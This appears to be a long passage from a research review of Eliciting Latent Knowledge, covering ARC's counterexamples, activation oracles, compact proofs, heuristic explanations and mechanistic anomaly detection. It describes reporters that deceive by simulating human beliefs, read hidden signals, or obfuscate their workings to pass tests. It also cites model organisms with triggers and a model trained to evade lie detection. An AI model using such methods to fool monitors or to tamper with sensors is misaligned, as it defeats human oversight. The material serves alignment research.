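A direct translator and a human simulator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Suppose a reporter answers that the diamond is in the room at 10 minutes and at 11 minutes. The direct translator's answers may fit together because the predictor has a neuron for each fact and a strong connection between the two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about using this difference than about any other approach, although they had no precise definition of a "reason".

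Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that turns the difference into an experiment, which he sets out in *ELK Thought Dump*. The algorithm, as ARC describes it, is:

1. Pick a scene, a question and a new answer, such as "the diamond is gone".
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. Rerun all the later steps of the predictor.
4. Ask the reporter other questions about the changed state, without telling it about the change.
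5. Have people judge whether the answers are plausible together.

Step 4 is meant to catch the human simulator. The people running the test might request a scene in which the diamond is gone but the video looks the same. They know the diamond is gone because they specified it, even if they don't understand how such a theft could happen. A simulator that relies only on the video will answer that the diamond is there.

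The procedure resembles an interchange intervention, but the inserted value comes from a search instead of a run on another input, so it may be a value that never occurs naturally. A bad reporter can exploit this by checking one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If something has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing a short message takes a much smaller change than rearranging everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so step 2 will select the message. All the later answers will then be consistent with it.

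Demski had also found this counterexample, and said that such a reporter seems suspicious because it always reads from the same place. But resampling that place wouldn't necessarily expose it, because every value taken from an ordinary scene means "answer normally". The answers therefore stay the same, as with the dormant backup routes in the previous section. Adding noise might erase the message, but a reporter could spread copies over many activations, and enough noise to destroy them all might disturb the direct translator more than this reporter.

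ARC's other objection is that the intervention may be impossible to define. A predictor might store a list of claims in some internal language, in locations that depend on the order in which it derived them. Changing one fact could then require editing entries throughout the list, and no small change would correspond to "the diamond is gone".

### Hiding some of the activations

Several contestants proposed showing the reporter only part of the predictor's state, hoping that this part would be enough to translate but not enough to simulate a person. One version assigns a small, fixed set of activations to each question. It fails for a predictor that keeps a shifting list of claims, because the relevant fact may be stored in different activations in the next scene.

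Letting the reporter choose its own activations, with a penalty for each one it uses, solves that problem, but the penalty can reward switching to simulation. In some scenes, the reporter needs fewer activations to predict what a person will believe than to work out what is true. Some proposals instead penalised the reporter if a second model could reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter had read. ARC thinks this penalty can also reward simulation, since the activations that reveal what a person will believe may sometimes incur the lower penalty.

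Another version draws many random subsets of the activations and trains a reporter on each. ARC's counterexample is that human simulation may need far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 activations, simulation needs 10 others, and each subset includes every activation independently with probability p. At p = 0.999, a subset contains all the activations needed for translation with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It lacks at least one activation needed for simulation with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Out of 1,000 reporters, about 370 could translate, but only three or four of those would be unable to simulate. If translation needed a million activations, keeping the 37% would require a p so high that only about one subset in 100,000 would be unable to support simulation.

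Smaller subsets block simulation more often, but they almost never permit translation. At p = 0.99, about 10% of subsets block simulation, but only about one in 23,000 permits translation. The simulator may also be able to get the same information from several places, which would make it even harder to block.

A few direct translators could still be useful, because an operator could reject a plan if any reporter in a varied collection reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend this as a practical precaution. This works only if at least one reporter is a direct translator and none learns to raise false alarms.

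### Why obfuscation defeats tests of adaptability

A human simulator contains a model of how people reason, so it should be easy to turn into a program that predicts other things about them, such as how confident they are. Some contestants wanted to test for this by training a small model on the reporter's activations to predict human behaviour, or by measuring how much they had to alter the reporter before it could do so. They would reject the reporter if the small model was easy to train or the reporter needed little alteration.

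The counterexample is a human simulator with its workings scrambled. In the extreme case, it could use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that, given two equally long programs with the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled copy came from. ARC notes that many researchers consider such obfuscation possible, and that a reporter obfuscated this way would be useful for little except answering the questions it already answers. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the particular tests in the contest.

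Scrambling makes the reporter more complex, but it may still be simpler than the direct translator. In the example with invented numbers, scrambling could add up to 30 units to the simulator's complexity before it matched the translator's. Adapting the scrambled simulator could be harder than building a model of human behaviour from scratch. A reporter that is easy to adapt is therefore suspect, but one that is hard to adapt could be either a simulator or a translator. Scrambling also defeats an improved many-predictors penalty, which added a penalty for reporters that were easy to adapt to other predictors.

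Obfuscation hides how a reporter computes its answers but doesn't change the answers. If a simulator reads only the video, its obfuscated version's answers stay the same when an experimenter swaps the predictor's other activations. Tests that change the reporter's inputs can therefore still detect the obfuscated simulator, although reporters that rebuild the video or check for a signal can also pass them. Obfuscation does defeat tests that look for a model of a person inside the reporter.

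### What trained models do

ARC built these counterexamples for the worst case. Many trained models read the input when they should read another model's state, but models that hide their workings or respond to a trigger exist mainly because researchers trained them to behave that way.

The existing system most like the reporter is the activation oracle, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two similar methods, which they call verbalizers, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One of them, LIT, trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations.

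Li and colleagues first gave the verbalizers a standard set of questions, such as what currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The same model, given only the original text and the question, also scored 64%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for LIT. A reader can therefore rebuild enough of the input from the activations to answer from general knowledge, much as the rebuilding simulator does with the video.

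To find out whose knowledge the answers reflected, Li and colleagues trained target models on invented people. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the people's attributes fitted the stereotypes of their names, 3% when the attributes were shuffled, and 0% when they were entirely made up. With the shuffled data, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

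They also trained the verbalizer itself on made-up people. LIT was then no more accurate when the target had learned about these people too (24%, averaged over six attributes) than when it had not (27%). This comparison is close to the swap in the vault, because the text stays the same while the target's internal state changes.

These results don't show that the verbalizers are human simulators. They fall back on their own knowledge rather than a model of what a person would believe, and nobody selected them for matching human labels. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer can look accurate without reading anything specific to its target, which is the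 failure expected from the worst-case argument.

Using a copy of the target as the verbalizer makes this harder to detect, because the two share most of their knowledge. Using a different model would be a cleaner test, but it reads the activations badly. When Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer from another model family on Llama's activations, it scored 0% on currencies. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models explain their own activations better because they already work in the same representational space, an advantage that needn't involve introspection.

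*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing versions of a model that hint at different secret words but never say them. Three versions of the same model receive the same text up to the end of the user's message, so a verbalizer that names the right secret for each version within that span can't have got it by reconstructing the text. This is a practical equivalent of two scenes with the same video but different realities. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies the reverse failure, in which fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the activations.

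Researchers have also built a system close to the contest's most popular prize-winning idea, which was to reward a reporter if another model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information in a code, for example through its choice of words. The system, called a natural language autoencoder, uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). In large models, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the descriptions include false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. This shows that a description can be useful for reconstruction without being true, though it isn't evidence of a code. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*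 (2026) investigates whether a richer reconstruction target would help.

Reporters that spot-check the predictor or watch for a signal must behave differently under a special condition, and researchers have trained language models to do this. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists models that change their behaviour according to the year in the prompt, and others that show an ability only after a trigger word. An example of obfuscation comes from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which includes a model trained to evade the paper's method of reading its knowledge. These cases show that networks can learn the behaviours the counterexamples need, but not that ordinary training on human labels would produce them.

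Some evidence suggests that models respond to tampering without being trained to. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while they were writing. In every model, the text after the change became less probable by the model's own estimate, but the models almost never reported that someone had interfered. However, these changes were to words rather than activations, and a bad reporter would have to decode the change as an instruction as well as respond to it.

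Experimenters can check whether an intervention stands out by measuring how far it moves activations from their normal values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered activations at a position that affects a model's stated confidence and at the position right after it. Both changes moved the activations about equally far but had very different effects on confidence, so general disruption doesn't explain the difference. The check wouldn't expose a reporter that had learned to detect a message at one particular position.

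Another idea from the contest was to train on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, tell the model which evaluator produced each label, and then ask for the answer of a better evaluator than any in the series. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a small version in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting an answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting a wrong one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The improvement came from six of the nine training runs, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

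ARC worried that this approach would teach the model to simulate whichever evaluator the prompt describes, and that the model would fail when the prompt describes one that never existed in training. The addition experiment can't rule that out. A model that simulates a strict evaluator will give the same answers as a model that reports whether the sum is right, because any strict evaluator can add one-digit numbers.

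## Is the intended function cheaper to verify?

Swapping activations between scenes that people can label doesn't distinguish the direct translator from a human simulator that rebuilds the video, but the two might still take different amounts of work to verify. If the intended function reliably took less, developers could reward low verification work during training, or use it afterwards to choose between functions that fit the data equally well.

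### Four kinds of cost

A function's "cost" can mean at least four things here, and it can be low in one sense but high in another. Some tests for prime numbers, for example, are quick to run but hard to prove correct.

| Cost | What it counts | Can researchers measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | How much of the computation has to keep its values for a relationship to survive resampling of the rest | Yes, by experiment in language models with billions of parameters and by proof in small vision networks |
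| Running time | The operations needed to compute the function once | Yes, for a function somebody has, but nobody has a direct translator for a realistic predictor |
| Proof length | The steps in a proof that limits the function's error | Only for proofs that somebody has found, which may not be the shortest |
| Test runs | The experiments needed to reach a given confidence | Yes, and researchers can often predict the number |

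He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both the fixed part and the number of test runs in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Each test was an interchange intervention, which copied the activations of a chosen set of attention heads from a source prompt into the model's run on a second prompt with a different right answer. The test succeeded if the model then preferred the source prompt's answer. A set of heads is sufficient if its tests succeed more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time, and the size of the smallest sufficient set measures the fixed part.

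They prove that certifying a true claim with a risk α of error takes, on average, at least ln(1/α)/D* tests. D* is the information each test provides for telling the real network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. For a single set of heads with success rate μ and threshold τ,

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With a 5% risk and a 90% threshold, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 tests, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. If D* is zero, no number of tests is enough. This happens when someone sees only the two reporters' answers on scenes where both are right.

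He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads is sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Before each test, they registered a range that should contain the number of interventions 80% of the time, and it did for 89% of the certified claims. Showing that no pair of heads is sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, because they had to rule out every pair in the model, whereas a single example is enough to show that some pair is sufficient.

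Their results also show a problem with identifying a function by how much work it takes to verify. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. The fixed part therefore depends on the particular network, and two networks that behave almost the same way on a task can take different amounts of work to verify.

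### Why translation might be less work

The main argument for using the amount of computation as a signal is that the predictor has already computed much of what the direct translator needs. Suppose a question depends on whether a blurred figure in the vault is a guard or a thief. The predictor may have already computed this to predict what the figure does next, so the direct translator can look up the result. The human simulator has to do its own inference in a person's Bayes net to determine what the person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties meant to use this difference to favor the direct translator, and looked for a counterexample to each.

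The simplest approach is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, including how concepts relate and how to draw conclusions from them, while a direct translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. The difference could be even greater for a reporter that answers only one question, since the translator would need only a few concepts but the simulator would still need most of the human model.

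But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. To answer how many people are in a room, the translator might be fairly simple if the predictor represents rigid bodies. It has to be longer if the predictor represents molecules, and may get longer again for atoms and for fields. The translator could eventually become more complex than the human model. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example can't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect.

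A penalty on running time has a similar problem. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, a translator that reads even 0.1% of them has to read 10 billion values. A simulator whose work depended only on the human model would be faster once the predictor was large enough.

The human simulator may not have a fixed running time, because people's questions can require arbitrarily difficult inference. A larger predictor might solve harder inference problems, and the translator could reuse its solutions. The simulator would have to solve the same problems again or give worse answers. The translator's advantage could therefore grow as predictors improve.

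It would matter in training only if the training questions included such problems and solving them helped the reporter match the labels. That might not happen. For example, working out the contents of an encrypted message could take too much computation for a simulator, but the predictor probably can't decrypt it either, so the translator has no advantage. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than the one about complexity, and they leave open whether a carefully chosen dataset could give translation a large enough advantage.

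### Reading the predictor's early steps

Another penalty counts the computation needed to produce every activation a reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that uses the video is penalized for the whole prediction. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond.

Suppose simulating each minute of events takes 100 units of computation. A thief takes the diamond in minute 10 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen rips in minute 30. The translator can answer after 1,000 units. The human simulator can't determine whether a person will notice the theft until it has simulated the screen ripping, so it needs 3,000.

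In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera in minute 5 and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. The simulator can therefore answer after 500 units, while the translator has to wait for minute 10, so the penalty favours the simulator.

More generally, a reporter can save work by stopping once it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or a person will believe it is, while a translator has to look for an argument about the diamond itself. If this shortcut ever saves work in training without causing errors, training could select the bad reporter.

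### Checking answers against each other

All these penalties apply to one scene at a time. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising answers that don't fit together across scenes. For example, people could compare two scenes with almost identical actions and footage, where a small difference makes tampering obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering in that scene and deny it in the other, which would look suspicious.

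A penalty of this kind could greatly increase the computation needed for deception. If the checks use random sets of scenes, a simulator must answer a question about one scene without information about which others people will compare it with. It therefore has to search for an answer consistent with those it would give in a huge number of possible scenes. The translator doesn't need this search, because its answers all describe the same underlying facts.

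Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The checker can verify many more claims with two provers who can't communicate than with one. A single prover can choose whatever answer looks most convincing at that point, but two provers have to agree in advance on a story that covers every question either might receive. Finding such a story can take more than exponential time.

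The comparison doesn't guarantee that honesty will be the policy that takes the least work. A bad reporter could look for answers that satisfy every check people know how to make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The work needed to find them might depend mostly on what people can check rather than on the size of the predictor. If so, deception would still take less work than translation for a large enough predictor. They call this argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give translation a large advantage.

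### When low cost favours the wrong function

The argument about verification effort can also favor the human simulator. The simulator imitates the process that produced the labels, so its agreement with them may be the easiest thing to prove about either reporter.

Suppose someone could write the labelling process as a program that takes a video and returns a label. They could then prove that the simulator agrees with the labels by comparing the two programs step by step and showing that the predicted video is accurate enough. This proof wouldn't mention the diamond, whereas a general proof for the direct translator would have to follow the whole chain from the diamond to the label and show that nothing in the training scenes interferes with that chain.

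On a finite set of labelled scenes, either reporter's agreement with the labels can also be proved by running it on every scene and comparing the answers. The length of that proof depends on running time, so the simulator again has the shorter proof whenever it runs faster. A search for the function with the shortest proof of agreement could therefore select the simulator, which it was meant to exclude.

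Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose 0.5% of labels are wrong, the simulator reproduces every mistake, and the translator always gives the true answer. We want to certify, with a 5% risk of error, that a reporter agrees with the labels more than 99% of the time. By the formula above, the simulator needs at least about 300 tests and the translator needs about 1,900. No proof can show that the translator *always* agrees with the labels, because it disagrees with the wrong ones.

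Proving agreement with the truth would be more useful than proving agreement with the labels. But someone would first have to state, in terms of the predictor's variables, what it means for the diamond to be there, and that statement would already be most of a direct translator. How hard a function is to verify could still help people choose between functions for which they can state the right claim, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number.

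### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

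Each network seems to do this in two steps. The head first attends much more to larger numbers (each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4), then copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof in this study consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the network's real accuracy, for any network of this type. Most of the proof is the program's calculations, so Gross and colleagues measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use different amounts of the explanation.

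| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate how the head chooses where to attend | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The first proof treats the network as a black box and runs it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The second uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original input. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

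The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For instance, the head attends so little to numbers well below the largest that the proof can group them and assume the most harmful one is present. The operation counts in the table are rounded to powers of 2, so the last two proofs may differ slightly in length.

Resampling gives the unexplained parts of a network typical values, while a proof has to allow for the worst ones, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". An explanation that leaves out something important therefore leads to a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes up this idea and treats compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity at once.

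The results partly support that use. Many of the shortest proofs approximate the head's preference for larger numbers with a single pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was generally better for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. In later work on group operations, a family that includes modular addition, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026).

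### Small errors that add up

Worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic when a proof considers related parts separately. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the score of the right answer on half of the inputs and subtracts 5 on the other half, and a second part does the reverse, so their effects always cancel. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for a total of −10, which never occurs.

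Gross and colleagues avoided some of these losses. If the second part's effect depends mostly on a number that also affects the first part, the proof can move the shared portion into the first calculation before taking the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and the proof still takes about the same number of operations.

Other errors have no structure that anyone has found. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices together. A simple approximation to the final product has a small error. Approximating each matrix separately avoids the computation needed to multiply them, but it leaves several small errors that might compound. The guarantee has to allow for the worst combination, which is so many orders of magnitude larger than the real error that the guarantee is useless.

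Deep networks make this problem more severe. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove another obstacle, which is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of features from one shared list. If ε is the largest possible error in the description of a layer, then the error in the next layer is at most

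Kε + t,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error that arises there. If K is 3 and t is 0.01 in every layer, the limit after ten layers is about 295, even if the real error stays tiny.

The method gives a meaningful limit within a single MLP layer, but not for a whole model. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In the paper, crosscoders are trained to reduce this overlap. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the most influential feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Even with this training, the method does not give a complete proof for the whole model.

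### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also try to prove a narrower claim, that a circuit matches a network, without proving that the network is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for small vision networks. Its test is close to the definition of a narrow, local reason. The test holds the circuit at its values for one image and requires its output to stay close to the full network's for *every* set of values that the other parts take across a continuous range of images.

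To check this, they join two copies of the network. One copy processes the original image through the circuit. The other processes an image that can vary within a set range, and supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output can't move beyond a set limit for any image in that range.

Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and the method. Circuits built with the verifier always passed and were about the same size. Finding the verified circuits took between three minutes and an hour and a half, while zero and mean ablation took less than a second.

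The verifier makes it possible to certify a fixed part, but not necessarily to find the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six signals by XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of the signals are 1. The signals are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0.

The whole network returns x₂ because the repeated signals cancel. The first signal alone is therefore a sufficient circuit. But the second and fourth signals together also give x₂, and neither is enough by itself. A search that reached this pair by removing parts would stop there, with a circuit twice as large as necessary.

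They prove that a search that removes one part at a time can avoid the weaker failure, in which a circuit still contains a smaller sufficient one, provided that adding parts to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Some combinations of their guarantees ensure that this condition holds. Finding the smallest circuit overall still requires a search that takes more computation.

Proofs about language models have so far covered single layers or specially modified models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features that people can label. For each layer of GPT-2, they calculated a limit on how far the rebuilt activations could differ from the real ones when synonyms replace words in the input. The limits were much larger in later layers. Searches for bad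 cases also found larger differences in later layers, so loose calculations don't explain all of the increase.

Retraining one of the autoencoders to make verification easier lowered its limit by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff want to verify a whole model by linking the layers, so that every possible output of one layer lies within the range verified for the next. For the layer they examined most closely, the verified range was still about five times too small.

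In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead changed the model, taking one the size of GPT-2, removing or replacing operations that are hard to verify, and substituting short programs for some of its attention heads. The modified model contains a three-edge circuit that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or double quote mark. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to its final activations wouldn't alter the choice.

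Installing an understandable program didn't ensure that the model used it. In earlier experiments on a much smaller model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by sending information around the program. Somani therefore froze the rest of the larger model and trained only parts whose effect disappears when the program is switched off, so the training couldn't create a new route around it. The fixed part can vary greatly even between nearly identical tasks. For one such task, choosing the right type of bracket, the only exact circuit Somani found included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

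These results extend proofs to parts of larger models, but neither gives a guarantee for a complete, unmodified language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise describes compact proofs and provable circuit discovery as limited to small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

### Arguments that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. But ARC doesn't expect to prove much about large networks. It considers proof "too strict of a standard to be feasible", and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* sets out an alternative, the heuristic explanation, which is a mathematical argument that supports an estimate without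 guaranteeing it.

A lower standard than proof might help when errors accumulate. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If nobody knows how they are related, a proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If they are independent, the total will typically be around 10. It may be very hard to prove that a network's errors don't add up in the same direction, even when there is no reason to think they do. A heuristic argument treats them as independent until someone points out a connection.

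Alignment Research Center's *Research update* explains heuristic estimators with an example, estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any of the roots are calculated, the best estimate of each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of the sum is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. Each calculation is an argument that improves the estimate, and with all 20 the estimate is exact. A heuristic estimator would be a program that did this for any mathematical quantity. Like a proof checker, it would only assess the arguments it was given and wouldn't have to find them.

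Resampling tests are experiments based on a similar presumption. In the earlier example, the bits s and w always agree, and the model outputs 1 if either is 1. Suppose someone knows this rule but doesn't know that the bits always agree.

| Method | Assumption about w | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | w could have the worst value on every input | At least 50% |
| Heuristic argument | w is 0 or 1 equally often, independently of s | 75% |
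| Heuristic argument with one more fact | w always equals s | 100% |

Resampling makes w independent of s, so the middle figure equals the accuracy measured when w comes from a random input. Causal scrubbing also assumes independence wherever an explanation doesn't specify a relationship.

Resampling has to run the network, and it can miss events too rare to appear in the sample. A heuristic estimator would instead work from the network's weights and a set of arguments, so it could in principle estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has observed. Neither method gives a guarantee, and presuming independence can make a heuristic estimate too high or too low.

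ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments to check whether a network's answer on a new input comes from the usual mechanism. Researchers would find arguments that explain the low loss on trusted inputs, then use only those arguments to estimate the loss on the new input. If the estimate is high but the actual loss is low, something other than the usual mechanism must have produced the answer. Researchers wouldn't need to understand the arguments or know whether the usual mechanism was simpler or faster than the alternative.

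This depends on an estimator that doesn't yet exist in general form. ARC has proposed that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own errors, since it could then correct them. One formal version of this idea required the errors to average zero over a class of problems. It ran into difficulties even with simple arguments about two standard mathematical quantities, and ARC rejected it. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims for methods that predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a certificate that they do. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes the wider plan of finding heuristic explanations and using them to detect misalignment as an ambitious bet.

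## Can two mechanisms that give the same output always be told apart?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect when a model produces an output for different reasons than it does on trusted data, a task it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Besides an explanation of the usual mechanism, this requires a program that can determine in a reasonable time whether that mechanism or another one produced the answer to each new input. Paul Christiano has conjectured that such a program always exists if the mechanisms are different enough. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the conjecture and the case most troubling for it.

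### The conjecture

Let f be a computation that outputs 1 if the predicted footage shows a diamond. It might output 1 because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the camera. A discriminator is a second program that takes an input for which f outputs 1 and identifies which mechanism was responsible. According to the conjecture, any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms have an efficient discriminator. If so, ARC could detect tampering without knowing anything about it except that it differs from the normal mechanism.

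Christiano knew of no computation with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known way to tell them apart efficiently. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a computation's output and still be undetectable. But the conjecture covers every possible computation, including those in number theory and physics, so it is probably false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms", because people can change what counts as distinct to exclude an apparent counterexample.

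Some computations reveal that a structure exists without showing what it is. Suppose each of several workers can do only certain jobs. Make a square table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and zeros everywhere else. The table's determinant is almost certainly nonzero if every worker can have a different job, and is zero otherwise, but it doesn't show who should do which job.

Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

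### Why 561 looks prime

Christiano's hard case comes from tests for prime numbers. The Fermat test checks a number n in three steps:

1. Pick a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1.
2. Find the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

A prime passes for every a, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails with a = 2. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

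Fermat's little theorem explains why 561 passes. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, so p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, and all of these divide 560. So if one of these primes doesn't divide a, dividing a⁵⁶⁰ by it leaves a remainder of 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

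A prime n meets the same condition because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. The number 561 meets it because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560, so the test gives the same output as it does for a prime.

The Miller–Rabin test can tell these cases apart. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The test writes n − 1 as an odd number d times a power of 2, finds the remainder of a^d when divided by n, and squares it repeatedly. The table shows the results with a = 2 for 561, where 560 = 35 × 16, and for the prime 113, where 112 = 7 × 16.

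| n | 2^d | 2^(2d) | 2^(4d) | 2^(8d) | 2^(16d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 15 | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

For 113, the last number before the 1s is 112, which is n − 1, as the rule requires. For 561, it is 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, which would be impossible if 561 were prime. It also yields the factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, 66 is divisible by 3 and 11, and 68 is divisible by 17. The number 561 passes this test for only 10 of the 560 possible values of a.

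The Fermat test may already have computed this evidence. A program can compute 2⁵⁶¹ quickly by working through the binary digits of 561 from the left, squaring at each step. Its intermediate values include 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, which appear among its activations as 263, 166, 67 and 1 modulo 561. But someone who read those numbers would still need to know what a square root of 1 other than 1 and −1 means. Resampling a and looking only at the verdict wouldn't help, because 113 and 561 both pass for every a.

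### Finding the discriminator

In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to good-looking footage, a prime to a good outcome, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Random checks would rarely reveal the problem, since there are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only 7 Carmichael numbers. But a search with an extra requirement can exclude every prime and leave only Carmichael numbers. If someone asks for a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a, no prime qualifies, and the smallest answer is 561. Similarly, a system that searches for actions with good-looking predicted footage could end up tampering if tampering satisfies its other requirements more easily than guarding the diamond does.

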